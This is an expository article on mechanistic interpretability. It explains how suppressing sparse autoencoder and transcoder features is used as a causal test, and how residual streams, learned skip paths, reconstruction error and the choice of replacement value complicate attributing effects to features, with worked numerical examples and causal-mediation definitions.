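# Suppressing sparse features as a causal test, and how skip paths limit what can be attributed to them

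## Sparse features, skip paths and what suppression tests

A sparse feature is one unit of a learned dictionary that researchers use to break down the internal state of a neural network. It consists of an activation, which is a number that is zero on most inputs, and a fixed direction that the number multiplies. To test whether a feature affects the network's output, researchers suppress it by lowering its activation partway through the computation, then measure how much the output changes. This technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. Most of the work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

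The measurement is hard to interpret because a signal can reach the network's output by routes that bypass the features. These routes depend on the network's architecture.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. A layer has two components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes an update from it and adds the update on, so that after $L$ layers the vector at a given token is

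$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, the vector that stood for the token at the start. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream, and a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, uses the same unrolled equation. Both leave out a normalisation step that, for a fixed input, amounts roughly to a rescaling.

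Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it, so disabling something inside layer 12 leaves in place everything that layers 1 to 11 contributed. The embedding also has a direct path to the output that passes through no layer. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this path helps predict simple word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### Sparse autoencoders

The coordinates of $h$ are hard to interpret one at a time, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation in other terms. Its encoder computes a long list of feature activations from $h$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The training loss penalises the squared distance between this sum and $h$, and a second term penalises large activations so that few features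 stay on; some versions instead keep only the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as an equation that holds exactly:

$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + e.$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $b$ is a constant vector. The reconstruction error $e$ is defined as the true activation minus the dictionary's reconstruction, so the equation always holds.

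For a small example, take an activation with three coordinates, $h = (3.5, 3, 3)$, and suppose that two features are active:

- $f_1 = 2$ with direction $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$
- $f_2 = 5$ with direction $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$
- a constant $b = (0.5, 0, 0)$

The reconstruction is $(2, 0, 0) + (0, 3, 4) + (0.5, 0, 0) = (2.5, 3, 4)$, which leaves an error of $e = (1, 0, -1)$. Setting $f_2$ to zero subtracts $(0, 3, 4)$ from the activation. If the researcher keeps the error term, the network continues from $(3.5, 0, -1)$.

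The error in this example makes up about 7% of the squared length of $h$. Errors in real SAEs can be of similar size. Marks and colleagues report errors of 1–15% of the variance for SAEs with 64 features per activation dimension on Pythia-70M, a very small open language model.

### Transcoders and skip transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network. It gives no account of what an MLP does to that activation, and tracing one feature through the MLP to another can involve an unmanageable number of neurons, with a different answer for each input. A transcoder goes at this directly. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed and trained a wide, sparse dictionary to imitate the whole MLP:

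$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b, \qquad f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The machinery is the same as an SAE's, and only the training target differs. An SAE must return its own input, while a transcoder receives the MLP's input $x$ and must predict the MLP's output. Its reconstruction error is accordingly $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$.

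Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature whose encoder vector lines up best with the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

Sparsity has a cost here. With 32 active features, the sparse part acts on that input as a linear map of rank 32 at most, meaning that it can respond to at most 32 independent directions in $x$. A real MLP usually responds to many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, dealt with the shortfall by adding a plain matrix alongside the features. The result is a skip transcoder:

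$$\text{SkipTC}(x) = \underbrace{W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}})}_{\text{sparse part}} + \underbrace{W_{\text{skip}}\, x}_{\text{learned skip path}} + b.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. $W_{\text{skip}}$ starts at zero and is trained with the other parameters. It is not sparse, so any coordinate of $x$ can affect any coordinate of the output on every token, and the feature activations don't show this effect. Paulo and colleagues believe that, with this matrix, the features don't have to redundantly reproduce the linear part of the MLP. That is plausible, but they left analyzing what the matrix computes to future work.

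They also point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a skip transcoder for an MLP into one for the residual stream, since $(W_{\text{skip}} + I)x = W_{\text{skip}}x + x$. The residual stream is therefore a skip path whose weights are fixed by the architecture. Learned skip paths are also used outside models that approximate other models. *Beyond Dense States* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the same sum of skip term and sparse term into a working language model, where it produces each step of the model's internal reasoning.

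### Why researchers intervene

Researchers commonly name a feature after the text on which it fires, which makes it easy to confuse features with concepts. *Position* (2025) defines a concept as a property that an input has or lacks, and a feature as a number that the network or the dictionary computes. The two can correlate in the data for reasons that have little to do with the label.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE features that appear to track reasoning actually do. They ranked features by how much more strongly they fired on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens on which each feature fired hardest into text with no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of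 the candidates fired in response. For 248 of the features that did not, a language model wrote counterexamples, both text without reasoning that made the feature fire and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria were strict, as the researchers acknowledge, and they do not rule out features that combine a cue word with some part of the reasoning.

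These tests examine what activates a feature, so a feature that tracks the word "wait" could still drive the output. When Ma and colleagues added one candidate feature's direction to the activations of Gemma-3-12B, at twice the feature's highest natural strength, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. An addition that large may simply do damage, so the fall is weak evidence about what the feature normally does. It does show that a direction chosen by when it activates can have large effects without improving reasoning.

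*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the encoder to measure which tokens activate a feature and, separately, the decoder to measure which tokens the feature makes more likely. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which interventions had effects that a feature's activating contexts did not predict. In those experiments, searching by activation patterns alone could miss features with the desired effect on the output.

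How often a feature fires is also a poor guide to whether it is causal. Across 20 SAEs, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.24 between how often a feature fires and whether it counts as causal. The correlation was negative in three of the four SAE types, meaning that features that fired rarely were more likely to count as causal. The exception was TopK, at +0.74. The paper attributes this to TopK selection tying firing counts to activation size, which affects its gradient-based measure of causation.

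Recovering a network's true features does not show that they causally affect its output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a dictionary that recovered the correct directions with a precision of 1.00 in a toy network whose true features were known, but it classes this result as correlational. Its causal test set one feature's activation to zero and compared the drop in the matching output with the average change in all the other outputs. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a feature both to predict its concept and to have a causal effect on it, and they warn that many features extracted by SAEs may not meet the causal requirement.

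An intervention keeps the text the same and changes only the feature, which removes the cue words as an explanation. In the notation that Marks and colleagues use, the effect is

$$m(x \mid \text{do}(f_i = v)) - m(x),$$

where $m$ is a number computed from the output, and "do" means that the researcher sets $f_i$ to the value $v$ by hand (often zero, though the choice matters) and lets the rest of the network run on from there. On the input "The teacher", $m$ might be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature that carries the singular should, when suppressed, push $m$ upwards.

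Researchers need the same check when they trace longer chains of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders and traced which features influenced which others. The replacement might reach the same answer by a different mechanism, so they also perturbed the features in the original model. For a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features had a large effect on the prediction "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other group, as one would expect from two parallel paths.

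### Three routes around the features

Suppose that a researcher describes an MLP with a skip transcoder. The stream vector $x$ goes into the MLP, the MLP's output gets added back, and the new stream vector is exactly

$$x' = x + \sum_i f_i d_i + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b + e.$$

The constant $b$ is the same for every input and carries no information about this one. Every other term does:

```
stream vector x
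   |
   +--> features under test     sum of f_i d_i ----------------+
   +--> learned skip path       W_skip x ----------------------+
   +--> reconstruction error    true minus predicted output ---+--> sum --> later layers --> output
   +--> residual stream         x itself, unchanged -----------+
```

- **Residual stream:** it takes $x$ past the component untouched, with everything that earlier layers had added.
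- **Learned skip path:** it sends a linear function of $x$ into the component's output whether or not any feature fires.
- **Reconstruction error:** it contains the part of the component's true output that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and this part varies with the input.

Few experiments have all of these routes at once. A plain transcoder has no learned skip path. An SAE trained on the residual stream reconstructs $x$ itself, so only the error bypasses the dictionary at that layer and token, although later attention layers can still read from the streams at other tokens. The researcher can close the error route by passing on only the reconstruction, or keep it open by adding the error back, as Ameisen and colleagues do by giving errors their own nodes in the graph. When an experiment tests only a few features, the rest of the dictionary remains active.

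The small activation from earlier shows why this makes credit hard to assign. Suppose a later neuron adds the first two coordinates of $h$ and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 4. The sum is 6.5, to which the first feature contributes 2, the second 3, the constant 0.5 and the error 1, so the neuron outputs 2.5. Suppressing both features lowers the sum to 1.5 and the output from 2.5 to zero. But if the researcher removes only the error, the sum is 5.5 and the output is 1.5, so one of the 2.5 units appears only when the features and the error are present together. Suppressing the features one at a time makes credit even harder to assign, because the separate losses are 2 and 2.5, which add up to more than the whole output.

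A language model has thousands of such thresholds between the features and the answer, and nobody can write out its sum by hand. If suppressing features changes the model's output by a given amount, how much of the output can we attribute to those features?

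## How a feature is suppressed and what replaces it

Suppression edits one vector partway through a forward pass, the computation that takes an input to an output. Starting from the activation $h$ at some layer and token, the researcher:

1. encodes $h$ into feature activations $f_i$ and records the reconstruction error $e$
2. changes the activation of each feature in a chosen set $S$ from $f_i$ to a replacement value $c_i$
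3. decodes the edited activations
4. adds $e$ back
5. puts the result in place of $h$ and lets the later layers run

After step 4 the vector is

$$h' = \sum_{i \notin S} f_i d_i + \sum_{i \in S} c_i d_i + b + e.$$

The unedited activation $h$ differs only in having $f_i$ in place of $c_i$ for the chosen features, so subtracting one from the other gives the suppression formula:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} (f_i - c_i)\, d_i.$$

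A program can therefore skip the decoding and subtract directly from $h$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this at one layer of the residual stream with every $c_i$ set to zero. The formula is the same for a transcoder, except that $h$ is the MLP's true output.

With a TopK dictionary, suppression has to come after the selection of the $k$ largest activations. Otherwise the feature with the next largest activation takes the suppressed feature's place, and the experiment switches one feature on as it switches another off. Some SAEs also work in rescaled coordinates. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image encoder, the SAE receives $(h - \mu)/\alpha$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\alpha$ measures the typical spread around it. The feature's contribution must then be multiplied by $\alpha$ before it is subtracted from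 $h$.

### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

Some experiments skip step 4. The network then continues from an edited reconstruction, $\hat h' = h' - e$, and a comparison with the original model mixes two changes:

$$m(\hat h') - m(h) = \underbrace{m(\hat h') - m(\hat h)}_{\text{suppressing the features}} + \underbrace{m(\hat h) - m(h)}_{\text{dropping the error}}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the unedited reconstruction. It is the right baseline for an edit that drops the error, because dropping the error degrades the model's output even when no feature is suppressed.

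The neuron from the earlier example, with its threshold of 4, shows how the measured effect of a feature can depend on the baseline. It outputs 2.5 on the original activation and 1.5 on the reconstruction. Suppressing $f_1$ with the error kept lowers the output from 2.5 to 0.5, a loss of 2.0. With the error dropped, the output falls to zero, a loss of 1.5 against the reconstruction but 2.5 against the original model. The larger loss includes 1.0 that comes from dropping the error. The two legitimate answers, 2.0 and 1.5, still differ because the neuron's threshold makes the effect of a feature depend on what else is in the sum.

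The toy-network test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* drops the error, so the output layer receives only the edited reconstruction. In a language model, the error can be too large to drop. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, placed an SAE after each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On their prompts, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. Li and Subramani therefore kept the errors, computing each $e$ on the unedited input and holding it fixed, so that the model with the SAEs gives the same outputs as the original until someone changes a feature.

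When there are SAEs at several layers, fixing their errors also limits how a change can propagate. A change made at layer 5 alters the activation at layer 6, but the error at layer 6 stays fixed, so the change can affect later layers only by altering the feature activations there.

### Replacement values

If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation raises a token's logit (the model's score for the token before scores are converted to probabilities) by 0.5, the feature contributes 2.0 to the logit. Replacing its activation with $c$ changes the logit by $-0.5 \times (4 - c)$.

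| Replacement | New activation | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.0 |
| Mean over the dataset | 1 | −1.5 |
| Value from another input | 0 or 4, depending on the input | −2.0 or 0 |
| Reduction by half | 2 | −1.0 |
| Negative clamp | −4 | −4.0 |

The gain of 0.5 is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the researcher's choice of $c$.

Suppressing a sparse feature usually means setting its activation to zero. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses zero because there is no strength to tune. Zero also means that the feature is off, as it already is on most inputs.

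Replacing a feature's activation with its mean removes only the variation around that mean. If the researcher does this at every token, a sparse feature becomes weakly active wherever it was off.

Resampling replaces the feature's activation with its value on another input, so the replacement is always a value the feature has on some text. Counterfactual ablation is a more careful version that takes the value from a near-copy of the prompt in which only the relevant detail, such as the names, differs.

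A partial reduction multiplies the activation by $1 - \alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) scales its ablations this way in a model of 3D shapes. It also swaps features, which is equivalent to subtracting $f_i d_i$ and adding $f_i d_j$. Replacing a feature that set a part's location with an equal amount of another such feature moved the part to the new location without changing its form.

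Clamping the feature to −4 lowers the logit by 4.0, twice the feature's original contribution. Half of that change comes from removing the feature and half from adding its direction in reverse. If activations cannot go below zero, as in a ReLU dictionary, no input produces this negative value. A large effect from a negative clamp shows that the network is sensitive to the direction, but it doesn't measure what the feature was doing.

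A badly chosen replacement value can hide an effect as well as exaggerate it. In a sanity check for *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a learned direction pointed the opposite way from the true feature. Forcing the activation up with the wrong sign pushed the output below zero, and a ReLU then set it to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

Real gains also vary from input to input. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the average effect of zeroing a feature at one position into two terms:

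$$-\,\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] \;-\; \text{Cov}(f, \Gamma),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the downstream gain, the change in output per unit of activation. The covariance is large for features that fire rarely. Suppose that a feature fires at 4 on 1% of inputs, with a gain of 0.5 there and 0.1 everywhere else. Its mean activation is 0.04 and the mean gain is 0.104, so the product of the means predicts an average drop of about 0.004. The true average is 0.01 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.02, nearly five times as much. Multiplying a feature's average activation by an average gain is therefore a poor substitute for running the ablation.

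### Tokens, layers and duration

The formula applies to one vector, but a prompt has one vector per token at every layer. Editing only the last token leaves the feature in place at earlier tokens, where later attention layers can still read it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* zeroes its features at every position after the first, which prevents this at the chosen layer.

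The choice of layer determines what the subtraction removes. In the residual stream, $f_i d_i$ includes whatever the embedding and all earlier layers have written along that direction. In the output of one MLP, it includes only that MLP's contribution, so contributions from other components along the same direction may remain in the stream.

When a model generates text, it also matters how long the suppression lasts, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. They picked the three features with the largest total activation on easy mathematics problems and multiplied them by $1 - \alpha$ at layer 13, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. They suppressed the features only while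 the model was generating its reasoning.

| Feature suppressed | Output length | Share of distinct words | Boxed final answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +454% | −63% | 0% |
| 4416 | +410% | −37% | 10% |
| 8893 | +107% | −42% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the features support both reasoning and the formatting of answers, but the lengths suggest a simpler possibility, that the model may never reach its final answer. It normally writes that answer after the reasoning block, when the suppression is off, and it may not get that far if it repeats itself for several times the usual length. The missing boxes would then be weak evidence about formatting. Even if the model does reach the answer, it has to rely on reasoning that it wrote while the features were suppressed. The experiment measures the accumulated effect of many edits, and a single edit could have a much smaller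 effect. The formula for the new activation also doesn't specify whether the reconstruction error is added back, so some of the damage could come from an imperfect SAE.

### Lost information and off-distribution damage

Every replacement value in the table removes information about the input that the later layers would have used, and most also insert false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. In spoofing, the new value may make the network treat the input as a different one. It may also contradict the rest of the activation and leave the later layers in an off-distribution state, which ordinary inputs never produce and in which training gave the network no reason to behave sensibly.

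They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappears, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69, in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

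Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. Their optimal ablation replaces the component with whichever constant does the least harm over the whole task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

$M(X)$ is the original model's output on input $X$, $M(X, a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss from replacing the first output with the second. The average loss $g(a)$ is the loss gap.

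No replacement that is independent of the input gives a smaller loss gap than $a^*$. Let $A$ be any such replacement, constant or random. Its loss gap is the average of $g(A)$ over the possible values of $A$. Each value gives at least $g(a^*)$, so the average does too. Zero, the mean and a value drawn from an unrelated input are all replacements of this kind. Like $a^*$, they give the later layers no information about the current input, so any excess over the optimal gap must come from spoofing.

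The feature in the table gives a case small enough to work out. Suppose that it fires at 4 on a quarter of inputs and is off on the rest, which gives the mean of 1, and let the loss be the squared change in the logit. The average losses are then:

- 0.75 for the mean
- 1.0 for zero
- 1.5 for a value from a random other input
- 7.0 for a clamp to −4 on every input

The mean is the best constant here because the logit depends linearly on the feature and the loss is squared. Li and Janson show that the mean is best whenever these two conditions hold and the gain is independent of the activation. In a strongly nonlinear network, the mean can be arbitrarily bad, so they start from it and search for a better constant by gradient descent.

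Halving the activation gives a loss of only 0.25, below the supposed minimum. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a halved activation still depends on the input and later layers can still use it. A small effect from partial suppression may just mean that most of the information survived.

### How much the usual methods overstate

Li and Janson tested the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct continuation is "John". For the median component, the optimal gap was a small fraction of the gap under the usual methods. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which changes only the names and so should cause little spoofing.

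| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from another input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this standard, zero ablation overstated the typical component's importance about ninefold, and mean ablation about threefold. Zero ablation's low rank correlation is arguably a worse problem, because dividing every score by nine would not correct the ranking.

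The choice of replacement value also affects tests of circuits, which are small sets of connections meant to carry out a task on their own. These tests ablate everything outside the circuit, so spoofing by the ablated parts makes a good circuit score worse. The best circuits with 1,000 connections had a loss gap 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling.

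Optimal ablation also has limits. If a component normally carries strong, exact information, there may be no neutral constant, and some spoofing remains. The constant might also activate mechanisms that the network doesn't ordinarily use for the task, which would make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson doubt that this happens much on complex tasks, because so much redundancy would waste capacity.

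The choice of replacement value also affects what "importance" means. The optimal constant contains no information about the individual input, but the researcher fits it to the task. If a feature fires at 4 on every prompt in the dataset, the optimal constant is 4 or something equally harmless, so the measured importance is zero, even though setting the feature to zero would still lower the logit by 2.0. Optimal and mean ablation test whether the feature's variation within the task matters, while zero ablation tests whether its presence matters. On a narrow set of prompts, the two kinds of test can give very different results that are both correct.

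Li and Janson did not test sparse features, and their ratios may not carry over to them, because zero is the most common value of a sparse feature but an unusual output for an attention head. Suppressing a feature can still push the activation off-distribution by creating an unusual combination of values, such as when the "Michael Jordan" feature is off while everything else in the activation still indicates Michael Jordan. Li and Janson point out that almost any edit inside a network creates some such mismatch, because the network's internal values largely determine one another. An edit causes spoofing only if the later layers respond to the mismatch.

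### Whether conclusions survive a change of method

The size of an effect depends heavily on the replacement, so recent work has checked whether the conclusions do too. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean instead of zero ablation, across five models and six tasks. In each experiment, they ablated the circuit for one task and recorded the drop in accuracy on that task and on the others. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons.

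Zero ablation and mean ablation led to the same conclusions. Ablating a circuit of whole components damages every task about equally, while ablating a neuron circuit mainly damages its own task. For one of the two selection methods, ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit, by an average of 29.4 percentage points under zero ablation and 36.1 points under mean ablation.

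The correlation of 0.97 is only partly reassuring. Accuracy detects only changes in the top answer, whereas Li and Janson's loss gap detects any shift in the probabilities. Zero and mean ablation can also cause the same off-distribution damage, and Li and Subramani did not run optimal ablation. The check also left out SAE features, which they tested separately on Gemma-2-2B with zero ablation.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) suppressed SAE features in more than one way, and one of their conclusions depended on the method. They tried to remove a concept, such as sports news, from a model while leaving related concepts alone. Full masking set the relevant features to zero. Their own method, APP, uses the size of an activation to estimate the probability that the concept produced it, then reduces the activation by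 that fraction. If the probability is 0.75, an activation of 4 becomes 1.

In the Gemma-2-2B experiments, full masking removed the concept least selectively of five methods on 36 of 40 measures. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, the most in every comparison. For news topics with one of the SAEs, full masking and APP were almost equally selective in accuracy (0.602 and 0.601), but full masking raised perplexity by 4.76 and APP by 0.23.

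Some of that gap is unsurprising, since APP changes the activations less. The larger problem is that the choice of method changes how SAE features compare with the model's ordinary neurons. With APP, editing SAE features was more selective than editing neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. With full masking (zero ablation), it was more selective in 19 of 40, about what chance would give, so an experimenter who used only that method would have found no advantage for sparse features on this test.

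## When a skip path makes a measured effect an upper bound

Researchers often treat a measured effect as an upper bound on what the features contribute. One argument for such a bound starts from a change made upstream of the features, such as a different prompt. The other starts from a run in which every feature is off and only the skip path remains. Both arguments depend on assumptions about signs, and both can fail even when nothing unusual is happening in the network.

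The same invented example will do for both. A model answers a question correctly, and its margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong one, so the answer stays right as long as the margin is above zero. On this input the margin is

$$4.5 = \underbrace{3.0}_{\text{skip path}} + \underbrace{1.2 + 0.5 - 0.2}_{\text{three features}}.$$

The third feature favours the wrong answer. "Skip path" here means all the routes around the features combined. A sum like this is exact when every term is added directly to the last residual vector, because the logits are a linear function of that vector once the final normalisation is held fixed. For terms added earlier in the network, the sum is only approximate because the later layers are nonlinear.

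### Total, direct and feature-mediated effects

Suppose first that a researcher changes only the input, replacing it with a reference input on which neither the skip path nor the features favour either answer. The margin falls from 4.5 to zero, so the input's total effect is 4.5, of which the features carried 1.5. Someone who knew only the total could conclude that the features carried at most 4.5, which is true here but not very informative.

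The vocabulary for this comes from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of the routes by which a cause produces its effect. A mediator is a variable that lies on one of the routes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that also work in nonlinear systems. Let $Y(x, z)$ be the output when the skip path receives input $x$ and the features take the values $z$. Let $z(x)$ be the values that the features take on input $x$, and let $x^*$ be the reference input. Then

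$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(x, z(x)) - Y(x^*, z(x^*)) \\
\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(x, z(x^*)) - Y(x^*, z(x^*)) \\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(x^*, z(x)) - Y(x^*, z(x^*)).
\end{aligned}$$

The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the features stay at their reference values. The indirect effect is the change in output when the skip path still receives the reference input but the features take the values the actual input would produce. In the example, the direct effect is 3.0 and the indirect effect is 1.5.

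Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the nicotine patch as a real example of this kind of split intervention, since it delivers nicotine without the smoke. Such interventions are rare in medicine. Pearl points out that measuring natural effects would normally require testing the same patients both with and without treatment, which is seldom possible. A researcher can run a neural network on the same input as often as needed, record the features in one run and insert them in another. The natural effects can then be computed directly from their definitions, but interpreting them remains difficult.

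Suppression follows a slightly different recipe. It keeps the actual input and takes the features away:

$$\text{suppression cost} = Y(x, z(x)) - Y(x, z(x^*)).$$

If the features are off on the reference input, as sparse features usually are, this is zero ablation of the whole set. One of Pearl's theorems relates it to the other quantities. He proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from $x$ back to $x^*$. The suppression cost is that reverse indirect effect with its sign flipped, so

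$$\text{suppression cost} = \text{total effect} - \text{natural direct effect}.$$

The first upper bound, that the total effect is at least as large as the effect lost to suppression, holds exactly when the natural direct effect is zero or positive. This means that with the features held at their reference values, the skip path must not oppose the change the researcher is measuring. The condition follows from Pearl's theorem, though this use of the theorem is an original derivation.

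Nabi and Shpitser use "natural indirect effect" for the suppression quantity, while Pearl uses it for the quantity obtained by inserting features into a reference run. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) calls the first the total indirect effect (features removed from the actual input) and the second the pure indirect effect (features added to the reference input). Both equal 1.5 in the example because the terms add.

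"Total effect" is similarly ambiguous, because it depends on what the researcher changed. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) measures a component's total effect on a later one by changing the component's value, and its direct effect by changing only the value passed along a single connection. By that usage, suppressing a feature measures the feature's total effect, including anything it does through later layers. The same number is also a feature-mediated effect of the input, and only this second description involves the skip path around the feature.

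### When the routes oppose each other

Now suppose the skip path contributes −1 to the margin and the features contribute +3. The margin is 2, and the model still answers correctly. Replacing the input with the reference lowers the margin from 2 to 0, a total effect of 2. Suppressing the features lowers it from 2 to −1, a drop of 3, and the answer becomes wrong. The total effect is not an upper bound on the features' effect here because the skip path offsets part of their contribution.

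Pearl's example of opposing routes is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of clots, so its indirect effect is protective. A trial that measured only the total effect could find little or no change in clots even if the direct effect were considerable.

The skip path and the features can push the output in opposite directions. A skip path that predicts the output fairly well on its own will overshoot on some inputs, and the features then have to subtract the excess. Wang and colleagues' training makes this likely, because one term of their loss pulls the skip path's own output towards the full target, so the features have to supply the remainder, whether it is positive or negative.

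Opposing routes also occur in ordinary transformers. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every component at once. It sometimes gave estimates near zero for components with a substantial effect. One cause they identify is that a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either one can be large relative to the net effect.

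They checked this by dividing the direct effect by the total effect. For the three most serious misses among the MLP nodes that their correction repaired, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, the last meaning that the node had no direct effect. If the direct effect and the effect through later layers add up to the total, a ratio of 12.2 implies that the effect through later layers was at least 11.2 times as large as the total and opposed the direct effect. That node's total effect is therefore not an upper bound on the effect through either route. These were the worst cases, though. Among nodes that had a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77, so most were not so extreme. The nodes were also ordinary model components, not sparse features.

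The share of an effect that the features mediate is especially hard to interpret when the skip path opposes them. If the skip path contributes −1 and the features contribute +3, the total effect is 2 and the features' share is 3/2, or 150%. Medical researchers run into the same problem. Over a third of the studies reviewed in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* reported a proportion mediated, and the review warns that this figure has no meaningful interpretation below zero or above one.

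When routes oppose each other, the share of an effect attributed to a layer can fall outside the range 0 to 1 even in a perfectly linear model, and clamping the share hides this. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) measures the share of an input change's effect that disappears when a layer is frozen at its original activations. It clamps this share to between 0 and 1 and counts the values that needed clamping as a sign of nonlinear interaction. Its stated reason is that a perfectly linear model would always stay in range. But if the skip path contributes 3 and the frozen part −1, with no interaction, the total effect is 2, the effect left after freezing is 3, and the share is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5.

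The paper found no values out of range and cites this as evidence that its encoder behaves almost linearly. The encoder is a fully connected network. If it has no skip connections, freezing an entire layer blocks the change completely, so the share is 1 no matter how nonlinear the encoder is.

### When the routes interact

The earlier neuron, with its threshold of 4, illustrates another difficulty besides signs. In this example, the reconstruction error is the skip path, and the reference is a state in which only the constant is present.

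| Present besides the constant | Input to the neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error only | 1.5 | 0 |
| Features only | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Features and error | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The natural direct effect of the error is zero, because the error doesn't reach the threshold without the features. Suppressing the features therefore removes the total effect of 2.5. The skip path still contributes, because 1.0 of that effect needs both routes. The measured effect of suppression includes this 1.0, so it is an upper bound on what the features do by themselves.

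Pearl gives an example with the same structure, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the treatment works only with aspirin. Holding aspirin at its untreated level of zero gives a natural direct effect of zero. Fixing aspirin at another level reveals an effect, which Pearl calls a controlled direct effect.

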